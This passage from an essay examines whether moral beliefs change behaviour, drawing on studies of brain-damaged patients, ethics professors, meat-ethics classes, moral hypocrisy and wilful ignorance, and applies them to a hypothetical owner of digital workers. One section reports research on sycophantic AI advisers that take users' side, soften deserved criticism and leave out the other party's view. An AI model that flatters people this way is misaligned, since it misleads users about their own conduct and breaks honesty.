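Critics have questioned each part of this description. *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (Roskies, 2006) discusses objections from Jeanette Kennett, Cordelia Fine and other philosophers that the patients may lack moral concepts, may use moral words only to report what other people think, or may be motivated after all. Michael Cholbi accepts that the patients understand moral concepts and are unmoved, but doubts that they believe what they say. He suggests that they may reason only hypothetically, accepting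 that *if* enslaving people is wrong then so is selling them, without believing that enslaving people is wrong.

Roskies replies that somebody who accepted only the conditional statement couldn't answer the question "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" The patients give the usual answers to such questions. Cholbi also argues that people who are bad at working out what others believe can't be trusted about their own beliefs. Roskies points out that Fermat presumably knew that he believed his last theorem when he had no grounds for attributing that belief to anybody else.

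Roskies argues that the damaged region connects moral thinking to the brain's systems for emotion and motivation, and that people need this region to learn moral concepts but not to keep them. Adults who are injured therefore retain their moral beliefs but lose the usual motive to act on them, while people injured very early in life never learn the concepts properly. Roskies compares the adults to patients with damage to the hippocampus, who can't form new memories of facts but still remember their earlier lives.

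This answers Cholbi fairly well, but the suggestion that the patients are motivated after all is harder to dismiss. Skin conductance measures arousal, and a person could have some motive to keep a promise without sweating at the thought of breaking it. The patients also make poor decisions about their own affairs, so they may have trouble turning any judgement into action, moral or otherwise. The samples are also tiny. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio's influential 1991 demonstration of intact social and moral reasoning concerned a single patient. At most, the cases show that a person can be able to say what is right without being moved by it, and they don't show how often that happens in people without brain damage.

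### Ethics professors and their colleagues

Ethics professors are probably the existing group most like people who have had years of good moral advice. They know the arguments and spend their working lives finding mistakes in them. The American philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have spent years checking whether this affects how ethics professors behave.

*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) relies mainly on a survey sent in 2009 to 980 professors in five US states. Replies came from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The respondents first rated various acts on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good, then answered questions about their own conduct. The survey's questions about meat covered only mammals.

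| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Professors in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating meat as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Reported eating no meat at all | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Did not think the typical professor should give to charity | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Reported giving at least 3% of income | 66% | 42% | 63% |
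| Correlation between how much they thought professors should give and how much they gave | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The ethicists had the most demanding views about charity, but their views were the least correlated with their giving. They reported giving about as much as professors outside philosophy.

Schwitzgebel and Rust found that ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to disapprove of eating meat, but they couldn't detect a clear difference in whether the two groups had eaten it at their last evening meal. Within each group, people who thought eating meat was bad ate less of it. Among the ethicists, 27% of those who disapproved had eaten meat at that meal, compared with 52% of those who didn't. If disapproval lowered the share who ate meat by about 25 percentage points in every group, the extra disapproval among ethicists should have put their share about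 10 points below that of professors outside philosophy. It was 8 points below, but the sample was too small to distinguish a difference of that size from chance. The comparison therefore can't show that the ethicists' beliefs made no difference to what they ate.

The survey can't show that their beliefs made a difference, either, since someone who already dislikes steak may find it easy to conclude that eating it is wrong. Schwitzgebel and Rust describe a rationalization view, on which people who reflect adjust their principles to match their behaviour. They contrast it with a "motivationally ineffectual discovery" view, on which reflection leads people to moral truths that have no effect on what they do. For example, a person could become convinced that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong and still eat as much of it as before.

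When researchers observed conduct directly, people's stated views sometimes predicted almost nothing about it. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent the professors up to three e-mails that appeared to come from students, asking about things like office hours. More than 80% of each group had said that it was bad not to answer students consistently. Professors who held this view answered 63% of the e-mails, and those who didn't answered 61%. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student and had definitely been reachable by e-mail, only 31% answered all three. Some said later that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognised. The researchers also promised half the people on their list a $10 donation to charity if they completed the survey. The ethicists' response rate was 59% with or without the offer.

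On voting, however, ethicists' conduct matched their moral views more closely than other professors' did. The correlation between thinking that voting matters morally and voting, according to state records, was 0.36 for ethicists, 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for professors in other fields. Averaged over all the behaviours in the survey, the correlation between view and conduct was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for professors in other fields, and chance could easily account for those differences.

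In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) combined 17 measures from all their studies, including slamming doors at conferences, paying registration fees, giving blood and keeping in touch with one's mother. With each measure weighted equally, ethicists broke the relevant norm 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%. Ethicists did worse on one measure, in that ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries.

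Many of these norms are minor and some are debatable. Carrying a coffee cup out of a meeting room, for example, matters little to most people's moral character. The researchers admit that they chose behaviour they could count, and they couldn't observe things like whether ethicists speak more gently to their children. By 2014, only one research group had done this work. Schönegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, later repeated the survey in German-speaking countries, where ethicists did report behaving differently about meat, in line with their stricter views. On most other questions, their results were similar to the American ones.

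In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) treat the findings as an initial challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning strongly influences how people behave. One possible explanation is that people mostly try to behave about as well as those around them. An ethicist might become convinced that everybody should give away a tenth of their income, but if her colleagues give 3%, she may feel that 4% is rather good.

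### The average link across many studies

The ethicists' average correlation of 0.20 is ordinary. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, combined 111 studies of moral identity, which is roughly how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. They found an average correlation with moral behaviour of 0.22, and it was about the same for helping others, avoiding harm and acting ethically in other ways.

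Suppose that half of a population has a strong moral identity and that half of the population behaves well on some occasion. A correlation of 0.22 would mean that 61% of the people with a strong moral identity behave well, compared with 39% of the rest. An employer or a charity would notice that difference over thousands of people. But the correlation is little help in predicting what one particular person will do, since moral identity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in behaviour.

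The link may be even weaker than this suggests, because Hertz and Krettenauer found larger effects in studies that relied entirely on self-reports. People who like to think of themselves as moral may also remember their conduct as better than it was. The professors who wrongly believed that they answered every e-mail show that self-reports can be mistaken.

Hertz and Krettenauer conclude that moral identity predicts behaviour no better than other psychological measures do. Many psychologists had expected it to do better, because it seems to capture motivation as well as belief. A person can judge that honesty is right without much caring whether she is honest, but it is harder for her not to care if she regards honesty as central to who she is. Moral judgement is also only modestly related to behaviour, with earlier reviews finding that it accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in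 conduct.

### Teaching students the ethics of eating meat

Surveys can't establish whether changing someone's moral views would change what they do. To find out, researchers need to change people's views and then observe their behaviour. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer did this in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), and they disagreed in advance about what would happen. Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for his arguments against eating meat, thought that students who studied those arguments would buy less meat. Schwitzgebel, with the ethics professors in mind, expected no detectable effect.

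Researchers divided 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by James Rachels arguing that eating meat is wrong, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could watch a short film with footage from factory farms. The other group did the same kind of work on giving to charity. They then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for the 495 students who had paid with their student cards. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a threshold that excluded most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other group.

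Schwitzgebel had been wrong. The fall came from many students cutting down a little, and only one seemed, from the receipts, to have become a vegetarian. The researchers had also posted the students vouchers for a restaurant that was advertising its vegan dishes, but found no effect on what they ordered there. Only a third of the vouchers were used, and in each group 10% of the students who used one chose a meal without meat.

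Arguments about charity were less effective than arguments about meat. Students who had read Singer's case for giving up luxuries were slightly *less* inclined than the others to say they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries. They may have resented the challenge, or only then realised how much Singer counts as a luxury, including spending $200 a month on restaurant meals.

The study didn't assign students to the two groups entirely at random, and all the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) addressed the second problem by using assistants with varied diets, and showed the film to only about half of the students. This time meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, while purchases by a comparison group of students from outside the courses barely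 changed. The effect was about as large when the assistant ate meat. Students who saw the film seemed to cut down more than those who didn't, but receipts were available for only 113 participating students, too few to be sure.

In the follow-up, 37% of students agreed before the class that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, and 54% agreed afterwards. Meat appeared in 35% of the larger purchases made by students who agreed, compared with 50% for those who didn't. If that 15-point gap were entirely due to their beliefs, persuading another 17% of the students should have reduced meat purchases by two to three points, but they fell by nine. The calculation is rough, since a yes-or-no answer is a crude measure of belief, but it suggests that much of the class's effect came from something other than changing this belief.

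The class may have prompted students who already agreed to act. A student who has thought for years that factory farming is wrong may do nothing about it until she has discussed it for an hour and has to decide about tomorrow's lunch. Others may have found meat less appetising, or students may have copied one another. At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall 39% did, but the proportion ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another, and in one room a student stood up and said they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected social influence had mattered most in the earlier experiment and rational argument least. Cokelet and Singer thought that reason might have played a larger part.

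Students' stated intentions also didn't fully predict what they did. Some agreed that they would eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for the next month, but 32% of their larger purchases still contained meat, compared with 47% among students who hadn't agreed.

It isn't clear how long such changes last. The Riverside researchers saw no sign of fading over several weeks, but they had few receipts from after that. Andrew Jalil and two other economists followed 215 students at Occidental College for an academic year after a class on how meat affects the climate and health. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that meat fell from about 58% of purchases to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level. The psychologist Nina Strohminger was surprised that a single class could have any effect, and suspected that another small nudge might reverse it.

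### Wanting to appear fair

The students in Riverside gave up very little, since a vegetarian sandwich costs about the same as one with chicken. C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, designed a series of experiments, first published in 1997, in which people had to give up something specific to do the right thing.

Each volunteer had to assign one task to themselves and the other to a second participant, who didn't really exist. One task earned raffle tickets for correct answers, while the other was dull and earned nothing. The volunteer decided alone and was told that the other person would think the tasks had been assigned by chance. Most people gave themselves the better task, and afterwards very few of them said this had been the most moral choice.

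Batson then gave volunteers a coin and told them in a note that most people think it fairest to give both participants an equal chance. Nearly everybody agreed that the most moral thing to do was to flip the coin or give the other person the better task. About half flipped it. In the first such experiment, ten people flipped the coin and nine of them ended up with the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, nine or more would have got the better task only about 1% of the time. Later experiments gave similar results, even when Batson labelled the sides of the coin to prevent confusion about what heads meant.

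Batson calls this moral hypocrisy, which means wanting to appear moral, to oneself and others, while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires. A person who loses the toss can decide that it was only practice, or that the best of three would be fairer. When volunteers made the decision in front of a mirror, about half of those who flipped the coin gave themselves the better task. Batson thinks the mirror made it harder for them to overlook the difference between their standard and what they were doing.

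Other evidence also suggests that appearances matter. Moral licensing is the tendency to behave worse after doing something good, as if one had earned the right to. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), a meta-analysis, reports evidence of this tendency when other people are watching and moderate evidence against it when nobody is. People may therefore care less about the moral credit they give themselves than about the credit others give them. But Batson's volunteers were alone, so reputation can't fully explain what they did. His samples were small, often a few dozen psychology students, and the raffle tickets he offered were a weak temptation.

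### Telling the explanations apart

A later variation on Batson's experiment comes closest to showing whether people who act against a moral belief hold it insincerely, are only weakly motivated by it, or have a stronger competing motive. Volunteers could have the experimenter toss the coin, which removed any opportunity to cheat. About 80% of those who wanted a coin toss chose this. They had nothing to gain by it except a fair result, so their belief in fairness was probably sincere and gave them a real motive.

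Batson then changed the tasks so that one gave uncomfortable electric shocks for wrong answers and the other had no consequences. Only about a quarter of volunteers let the experimenter's coin flip decide. Another quarter flipped the coin themselves, and nearly all of them avoided the shocks. Most of the rest took the painless task. Far fewer people than before were willing to leave the choice to chance, even though the moral question was the same. The most likely explanation is that many genuinely wanted to be fair, but wanted even more to avoid pain.

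These results compare groups, because different people faced the raffle tickets and the shocks. Nobody knows which of the volunteers who avoided the shocks would have been fair over raffle tickets. Some might also have changed their minds about what fairness required once they faced shocks, in which case their belief changed along with their conduct. The difference between a weak motive and one that was overridden is a matter of how much people stood to lose before it gave way, so researchers can tell them apart only by varying the stakes.

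None of the other studies does that. The brain-damaged patients might be sincere people with no moral motive, but the tests of their motivation are indirect. The surveys of ethics professors can't distinguish someone who condemns eating meat because her colleagues do from someone who sincerely condemns it but loves the taste. The teaching experiments can't either, and they add the complication that a class can change what people do more than it seems to change what they believe. A better experiment would record people's moral views before they knew the cost, then offer each person the same choice at several prices with nobody watching.

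### People with far more money and better advice

Nobody has run experiments on people who own a large share of the world's resources and have an AI adviser that reasons about ethics better than any philosopher. Some of the existing evidence applies to them better than the rest.

If years of studying moral arguments don't make ethics professors behave noticeably better, then giving everyone the understanding of an excellent ethicist may not improve their behaviour either. But an AI adviser could do more than a library of ethics. It could raise a moral question just before someone makes a choice, as the class did for students who were about to buy lunch, and it could suggest a specific action. For example, Ruth's adviser might ask her about deletion on the morning she is due to approve next year's budget.

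The students' behaviour also gives some reason to hope that people could come to act on beliefs about digital minds. A single class led students to spend less on chicken, even though chickens can't return a favour and most students will never meet one. Moral concern evidently doesn't depend entirely on the sort of mutual benefit that Suikkanen thinks shaped human motivation.

The comparison is weakest on how much people must give up to act well. A student could satisfy her conscience by choosing a cheese quesadilla, while Ruth would have to give up most of a fortune and accept higher costs for as long as her company exists. Batson's results suggest that fewer people act fairly when fairness requires a greater sacrifice, but losing a billion dollars may matter less to someone who has a hundred billion than a mild shock matters to a student. Experiments on undergraduates can't settle how wealth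 changes the sacrifice rich people feel they are making.

The professors and students in all these studies lived among people who mostly disagreed with the demanding view or ignored it. Moral convergence would also change that. If people take their standards from those around them, a belief that everyone shares could affect behaviour much more than the same belief held by a minority. But people see what their neighbours do more easily than what they believe. In a society where every owner privately thinks deletion is wrong but still does it, each could look at the others and conclude that her own conduct was normal.

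Finally, nearly all these findings are about averages. If ten thousand students each buy a little less meat, farmers will raise fewer animals, largely regardless of which students cut down. But if five people control most of the resources, the outcome depends heavily on which of them act on their beliefs. A correlation of 0.22 is almost useless for predicting that, and a nine-point improvement in the average owner would do little for digital workers whose owner hadn't improved at all.

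## Avoiding moral conclusions that would be costly

A person who never concludes that she is doing wrong can carry on without acting against her own judgement. Suppose Ruth only suspects that her digital workers have interests, and guesses that an honest inquiry might cost her billions of dollars. She could inquire and then change how she runs the company, or she could leave the question alone, which would cost her nothing and keep her conduct consistent with her beliefs.

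Most people do something like this on a smaller scale. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes a frequent flyer who thinks it is wrong to cause unnecessary emissions. He avoids finding out how much his flights emit, but likes to hear that planes are becoming more efficient and that other sources of pollution are much worse.

### A free button that many people don't press

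Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied this behaviour with a version of the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how much money she and a stranger receive. The dictator chose between option A, which always paid her $6, and option B, which always paid her $5, but the stranger's payment depended on which of two games they were playing.

| | Dictator receives | Stranger receives in the conflict game | Stranger receives in the shared-interest game |
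|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Some dictators knew that they were playing the conflict game. Of these, 74% chose B, giving up $1 so that the stranger would get $4 more. For the others, the experiment went as follows:

1. The dictator learned that she would earn more from A, but not which game she was playing. The two games were equally likely.
2. She could find out by clicking a button, which cost nothing.
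3. Whether or not she had clicked, she chose A or B. The players never learned who their partners were.

Spiekermann reports that 44% of these dictators didn't click, and that 86% of those who didn't click chose A. Among those who clicked and learned they were in the conflict game, 75% chose B, about the same share as when everyone knew. But because so many dictators in the conflict game hadn't clicked, only 37% of all dictators in that game chose B, half the share when everyone knew.

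The harm to the stranger comes from the dictator's decision not to look. If she looked and then gave the stranger $5 in either game, she would earn $5.50 on average. By staying ignorant and choosing A, she earns 50 cents more, but the stranger gets $3 on average, which is $2 less. She can still tell herself that A does no harm on average, because if she doesn't look, the stranger can expect $3 whichever option she picks.

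Some dictators may have chosen not to know only to avoid clicking or to be paid sooner. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed these motives by having each dictator open one of two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that didn't. Both took the same effort, and even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. About half of the dictators still chose not to know, and the share choosing B in the conflict game fell from 78% to 22%. Only 27 students played as dictators, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the pattern matches the original study.

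Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people have only an "illusory preference for fairness". Someone who cared about how much the stranger received would always look, since looking is free. Spiekermann mentions another reading that he and Arne Weiss had proposed, in which some people may sincerely think that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. But as he also argues, people ought to find out morally important facts when they easily can. If not knowing excused them, they could avoid the sacrifice by choosing not to check.

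### How common wilful ignorance is

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of experiments like this one, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect someone else. Linh Vu reports in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that 55% of participants made the generous choice when they knew the consequences, compared with 39% when they had to choose whether to find out.

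Some participants may have stayed ignorant for reasons other than wanting an excuse. They may have been distracted, or they may have planned to take the $6 in any case and had no use for the information. Vu points out that people who chose to look were about 7 percentage points more generous than people who were simply told, which rules out distraction as the whole explanation but doesn't rule out indifference. *Why do we engage in wilful ignorance?* (Reynolds, 2023) describes a few experiments that provide better evidence of excuse-seeking. In these, 20% to 40% of participants said they would pay to stay ignorant, which a distracted or indifferent person would have no reason to do.

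The participants came mostly from Germany and the United States, and only small sums were at stake. When people could avoid the information, they still made about 70% as many generous choices, so the effect is limited. Ruth has a far stronger incentive not to look than any of these participants had.

### Convenient beliefs about what is fair

In these experiments, people avoid learning a fact about money. But Ruth could know every fact about her workers and still adopt a convenient view of what she owes them, so it matters whether people also change their moral principles to suit themselves.

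An experiment by the economist James Konow, which Spiekermann describes, suggests that some people avoid moral conclusions that would cost them money. Participants each stuffed ten envelopes, but Konow credited some of them with more money per envelope than others and told everyone that the difference was arbitrary. The better-paid member of each pair then divided the pair's joint earnings. These people kept 59% on average, although their partners had done the same work. Konow then asked them to divide money between two strangers who had also been credited unequally for the same work. They had nothing to gain this time, but among those whose choices fitted his theory, 39% still gave more to the better-paid stranger. People who made only this second decision divided the money equally.

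Some participants seem to have come to believe in the principle they had just profited from. Spiekermann notes that they may instead have identified with the stranger who resembled them.

People can also bias their beliefs about what others think is fair. Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez had one player propose how to split $10 with another. The proposer could offer an equal split, offer $2 and keep $8, or let a coin decide between the two. Proposers stood to gain from the coin, and 81% of them thought that tossing it was fair. On average, they guessed that 76% of the other players would agree, but only 51% did. Spiekermann adds that such beliefs are easier to keep when everyone around a person shares them. If Ruth mostly talks to other owners of AI companies, she may hear little that challenges the view that digital workers are tools.

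Incentives can improve moral beliefs as well as worsen them. Moorhouse and MacAskill's Forethought essay gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that ended the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A law that made deleting digital workers unprofitable might similarly lead their owners, after some years, to believe that deleting them is wrong.

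### Reflection with some answers ruled out

Today, people who don't examine their moral views can say they have no time or that the questions are too hard. Advanced AI would weaken both excuses. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that each person could eventually run billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought. Reflecting would then take almost as little effort as clicking the button in the dictator game, and the main sacrifice would be in acting on the answer.

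They doubt that most people would want to reflect on what is good. They suspect that people would most commonly dismiss the idea as confused, assume that reflection wouldn't change their views, or see the person they would become as undesirably alien.

Others might agree to reflect as long as certain beliefs stayed fixed. A person might ask an AI adviser to work out what she should do assuming that her religion is true, or that the interests of biological humans come before everything else. If Ruth imposed the second condition, her adviser could reason flawlessly for any length of time without concluding that she should stop deleting digital workers.

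A believer who is certain of her religion can hold it fixed during reflection without evading anything, because she sees no more reason to suspend it than most people see to suspend their belief that torture is wrong. But if two people hold different beliefs fixed, more reflection won't bring them to agree about those beliefs.

In a survey of about 1,000 online workers in the United States, more than 80% thought it unlikely that they would change their minds on a moral question in the next ten years. Most of those who thought early abortion morally acceptable said they would still think so even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. They could be stubborn, but they could also be consistent, since someone who bases her view on a woman's right to control her body needn't think that the fetus's consciousness determines whether abortion is acceptable.

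The same people were much more open to procedures for deciding social policy. They answered questions about whether good policy comes from democratic decisions, from debates between well-meaning experts, from thinking about an issue for a very long time, and from four other sources. They then imagined a future society of extremely intelligent and well-intentioned people in which each procedure had reached the opposite of their own view on abortion. On average, they still approved of every procedure except asking what their friends and family thought.

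This is encouraging, though people tend to agree with statements put to them in surveys, and most of these participants expected the procedures to end up closer to their own views. They were also judging policy for a whole society. They could agree that an imaginary democracy may overrule them on abortion without giving anything up, whereas Ruth would have to let the outcome decide what happens to her fortune.

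### Advisers that agree with the person asking

A person who does want an honest answer may not get one. AI models often agree with or praise their users too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

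Reddit votes are a poor guide to moral truth, so Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, also checked whether models contradict themselves when given both sides of the same conflict in separate conversations. In one pair, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get angry with a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner, and then the mother asks whether it was wrong to go. A model that tells both of them they weren't at fault is being sycophantic to at least one. A DeepSeek model did this with 43% of pairs on the company's consumer website and 82% through its developer interface. The direction of that gap was unusual, since the consumer versions generally flattered people more across the models and measures studied, which also included softening deserved criticism. The test is somewhat harsh, because the models had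 to say simply whether the person was at fault, and in some family arguments nobody is much to blame.

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that seven models were more agreeable or less committal when replying to the person concerned than when assessing the same acts independently. Ruth might get a franker answer by describing her company as somebody else's.

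Flattery seems to affect what people think they should do. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to a model that didn't flatter them, and were 10% less willing to do things like apologise. In a related experiment with imagined conflicts, flattery had a stronger influence on people who regarded their adviser as objective. That is a bad sign if people will one day have good reason to think AI advisers wiser than any human. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also reported that the flattering model's replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or how things looked to them. Someone who relies on such a model can stay ignorant of the harm she has done without deciding to.

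Not every study finds this. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering model with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation, people who had used the flattering model were no more inclined to blame the other person in a conflict, and no worse at taking that person's perspective. In Cheng's experiments with imagined conflicts, the comparison reply told people they were in the wrong, which may have produced some of the effect.

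There is better evidence that people like being flattered. Participants in Cheng's experiments rated the flattering replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model without telling them which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

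These people were discussing personal dilemmas, and it is reasonable to want comfort when a relationship is going badly. They might choose differently if they were deciding how to use a galaxy. But companies have a commercial reason to build models that people enjoy talking to, and rich customers could have advisers made to their taste. Ruth owns an AI company, so she could have her adviser retrained, and a sole ruler might never meet an adviser who disagreed.

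### If the correct view is alien

If moral realism is true and the correct moral view is as alien as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, people may reject it even after hearing it from an honest adviser.

Some views that philosophers already defend show how far the correct moral view could be from what people want. According to total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that, on this view, the shift to smaller families over the past two centuries has arguably been an enormous loss. If women in the United States had kept having at least four children each, more than a billion people might now live there. On a view that values only pleasure, the best life might be a state of uniform bliss in which a person has hardly any preferences left. Many people would prefer the present even if they learned that this was the ideal future.

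People might refuse to believe an unwelcome moral conclusion, or believe it and refuse to act on it. Disbelief could be reasonable. If an AI adviser told Ruth that her love for her children had no moral importance, she would have more reason to doubt the adviser than to give up that love. Even an honest AI can make a mistake in a very long argument, and she has no way to check it all.

The same thought counts against the most extreme version of the claim. If people's moral intuitions are evidence about what is right, the truth is unlikely to conflict with nearly all of them. If they aren't evidence, it is hard to see how an adviser could discover the truth, or how anyone could tell that it had. A milder version is more plausible. The correct view might follow from principles that most people accept, such as that everyone's suffering matters equally, and still require sacrifices that hardly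 anyone wants to make. Ruth would understand such a view but dislike it.

### Declining to follow an idealised self

People who reject moral realism could face a similar choice if they think a person should aim at what she would want after idealised reflection. In a 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether those hypothetical wishes have that kind of authority over her.

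Carlsmith's argument starts from the many ways in which a person could be idealised. Moorhouse and MacAskill list some of the choices involved, such as how to resolve conflicts between a person's preferences, how much weight to give her intuitions compared with simple theories, and how far she may move from where she started. Different choices would produce different idealised Ruths, who might disagree about whether to keep the company. Ruth can't settle the matter by asking an idealised Ruth which procedure is best, because she would first have to decide which one to ask. If there are no moral facts independent of what people want, nothing outside her settles it either. Carlsmith concludes that she has to decide for herself how much authority to give any of these hypothetical people.

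This leaves plenty of room for correcting mistakes. If Ruth doesn't want her workers to suffer but wrongly believes they can't, a better-informed Ruth can tell her something she already has reason to care about. But a Ruth who has thought for a million years might no longer care about her children, and might recommend spending their inheritance on something present-day Ruth can't understand. Present-day Ruth can accept that this later Ruth is cleverer and has made no errors, and still decline to become her.

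But anyone can use this reasoning to escape an unwelcome conclusion. A slaveholder could have said that a version of himself who freed his slaves would be a stranger to him. Carlsmith's argument gives no general way to tell a reasonable refusal from a self-serving one, but the timing of the refusal is a clue. If Ruth chooses a procedure because it seems wise, and disowns it only when she learns what the answer would require her to give up, she behaves much like Batson's volunteers, who decided that the coin toss didn't count after they had lost it. The argument is also weaker if moral realism is true. Ruth might then doubt that an idealised version of herself had found the moral truth, but disliking the answer wouldn't make it less true.

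### People who would want to know

Many people don't avoid the truth. About 60% of participants in the experiments on wilful ignorance chose to find out how their decisions would affect others, and nearly half of the people who tried Ibrahim's three models preferred one that didn't flatter them. Removing the opportunity for excuses seems to help. Reynolds describes two studies in which people had to say how altruistic they were before being offered the information, so they could no longer pretend they would have been generous had they known. In those studies, 80% were willing to find out. An adviser could similarly ask Ruth, before either of them knew whether her workers had interests, what she would do if they did.

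An adviser could also introduce a strange conclusion gradually. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that the case is less clear when a person's wiser self has time to lead her through the reasons, though they still expect that people will often be unmoved. An argument that wouldn't persuade Ruth in an afternoon might persuade her over 20 years, if the adviser began with things she already believes and let her get used to each step before the next. She might accept first that some digital minds can suffer, later that deleting them can harm them, and only then consider what this means for her budget.

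If an AI adviser takes someone through a moral argument one step at a time, she may guess where it is heading and stop, especially once the next step seems to require a sacrifice. A patient and skilful adviser could also lead her to a false conclusion this way. Checking each step with AI advisers trained by different companies would offer some protection, as long as she didn't just believe whichever one suited her.

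Reflection may also change what people want, so that acting on a conclusion seems like much less of a sacrifice. Someone who loves steak may dread being persuaded to give it up, then find after a year without it that he no longer wants any. If thinking about her workers made Ruth care about them, she might not see protecting them as a loss. People who judge a sacrifice only by what they want now will therefore overestimate how much they would mind it.

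That helps only if she agrees to begin, and some people will object more to having their desires changed than to losing their money. People do accept such changes when they decide to have a child. They usually expect to care about different things afterwards, and few think of the parent they will become as an alien. But they have grown up among parents and can see roughly what the change involves, whereas the first people to reflect for the equivalent of a million years would have no one else's experience to learn from.

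## Whether wealth and time shift resources towards moral ends

Suppose Ruth comes to believe that she owes most of her fortune to strangers, but the belief motivates her only slightly. Two arguments suggest that a slight motive might be enough to shift resources towards moral ends, even if people stay as selfish as they are now. The first is that people who become very rich run out of things they want for themselves, so they end up spending most of their money on moral ends even if their wish to do good is weak. The second is that people who care about the distant future save more than others do, and gradually come to own more of the world.

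### A weak motive and a very large fortune

The first argument comes from Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay for Forethought. A second house usually adds less to its owner's life than the first did, and a tenth adds almost nothing, but helping a thousandth stranger can do as much good as helping the first. Someone with little money will therefore spend it mostly on herself, but if she becomes rich enough, she will get more of what she wants by giving her next dollar away.

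A simple model makes this precise. Ruth spends x dollars on herself and y dollars on others, and she tries to make U as large as possible, where

U = a·ln(x) + b·y

The logarithm, ln(x), means that each doubling of her own spending adds the same amount to U, so going from $1 million to $2 million adds only as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000. The number a measures how much she cares about her own spending, and b measures how much she cares about each dollar that others receive.

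An extra dollar that Ruth spends on herself adds a/x to U, which shrinks as x grows, while an extra dollar for others always adds b. She therefore spends on herself until a/x falls to b, at x = a/b, and gives away everything beyond that. If a/b is $1 million, she gives nothing until she has more than $1 million. She gives 50% of her wealth if she has $2 million and 99.9% if she has $1 billion.

With a weaker moral motive, Ruth would keep more before she started to give, but she would still give away most of a large enough fortune. If b were a thousand times smaller, a/b would be $1 billion, and she would give away 99% of her $100 billion. She would keep more than half only if a/b were above $50 billion. In that case, after spending $1 million on herself, she would value another dollar for herself more than 50,000 times as much as a dollar for strangers.

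Some rich people say their selfish wants have run out in this way. In *My Philanthropic Pledge*, the investor Warren Buffett (2010) wrote that spending more than 1% of his shares on himself and his family wouldn't make them any happier. He liked having a private plane but thought half a dozen homes would be a burden. He promised more than 99% of his wealth to philanthropy, and said his family would give up nothing they needed or wanted.

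Buffett may have run out of things he wanted partly because of the limits on what he could buy in 2010. He could not have bought another thousand years of healthy life, or AI systems to manage six homes without bothering him. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced technology to give people many more ways to spend money on themselves.

### Wants that never run out

Some selfish wants might grow in step with a person's resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who thinks that 2,000 years of bliss would be twice as good for her as 1,000, or who wants as many blissful copies of herself as possible. Other people might collect galaxies, or want more and more shrines to themselves. A third term, c·x, adds a want like this to the model:

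U = a·ln(x) + c·x + b·y

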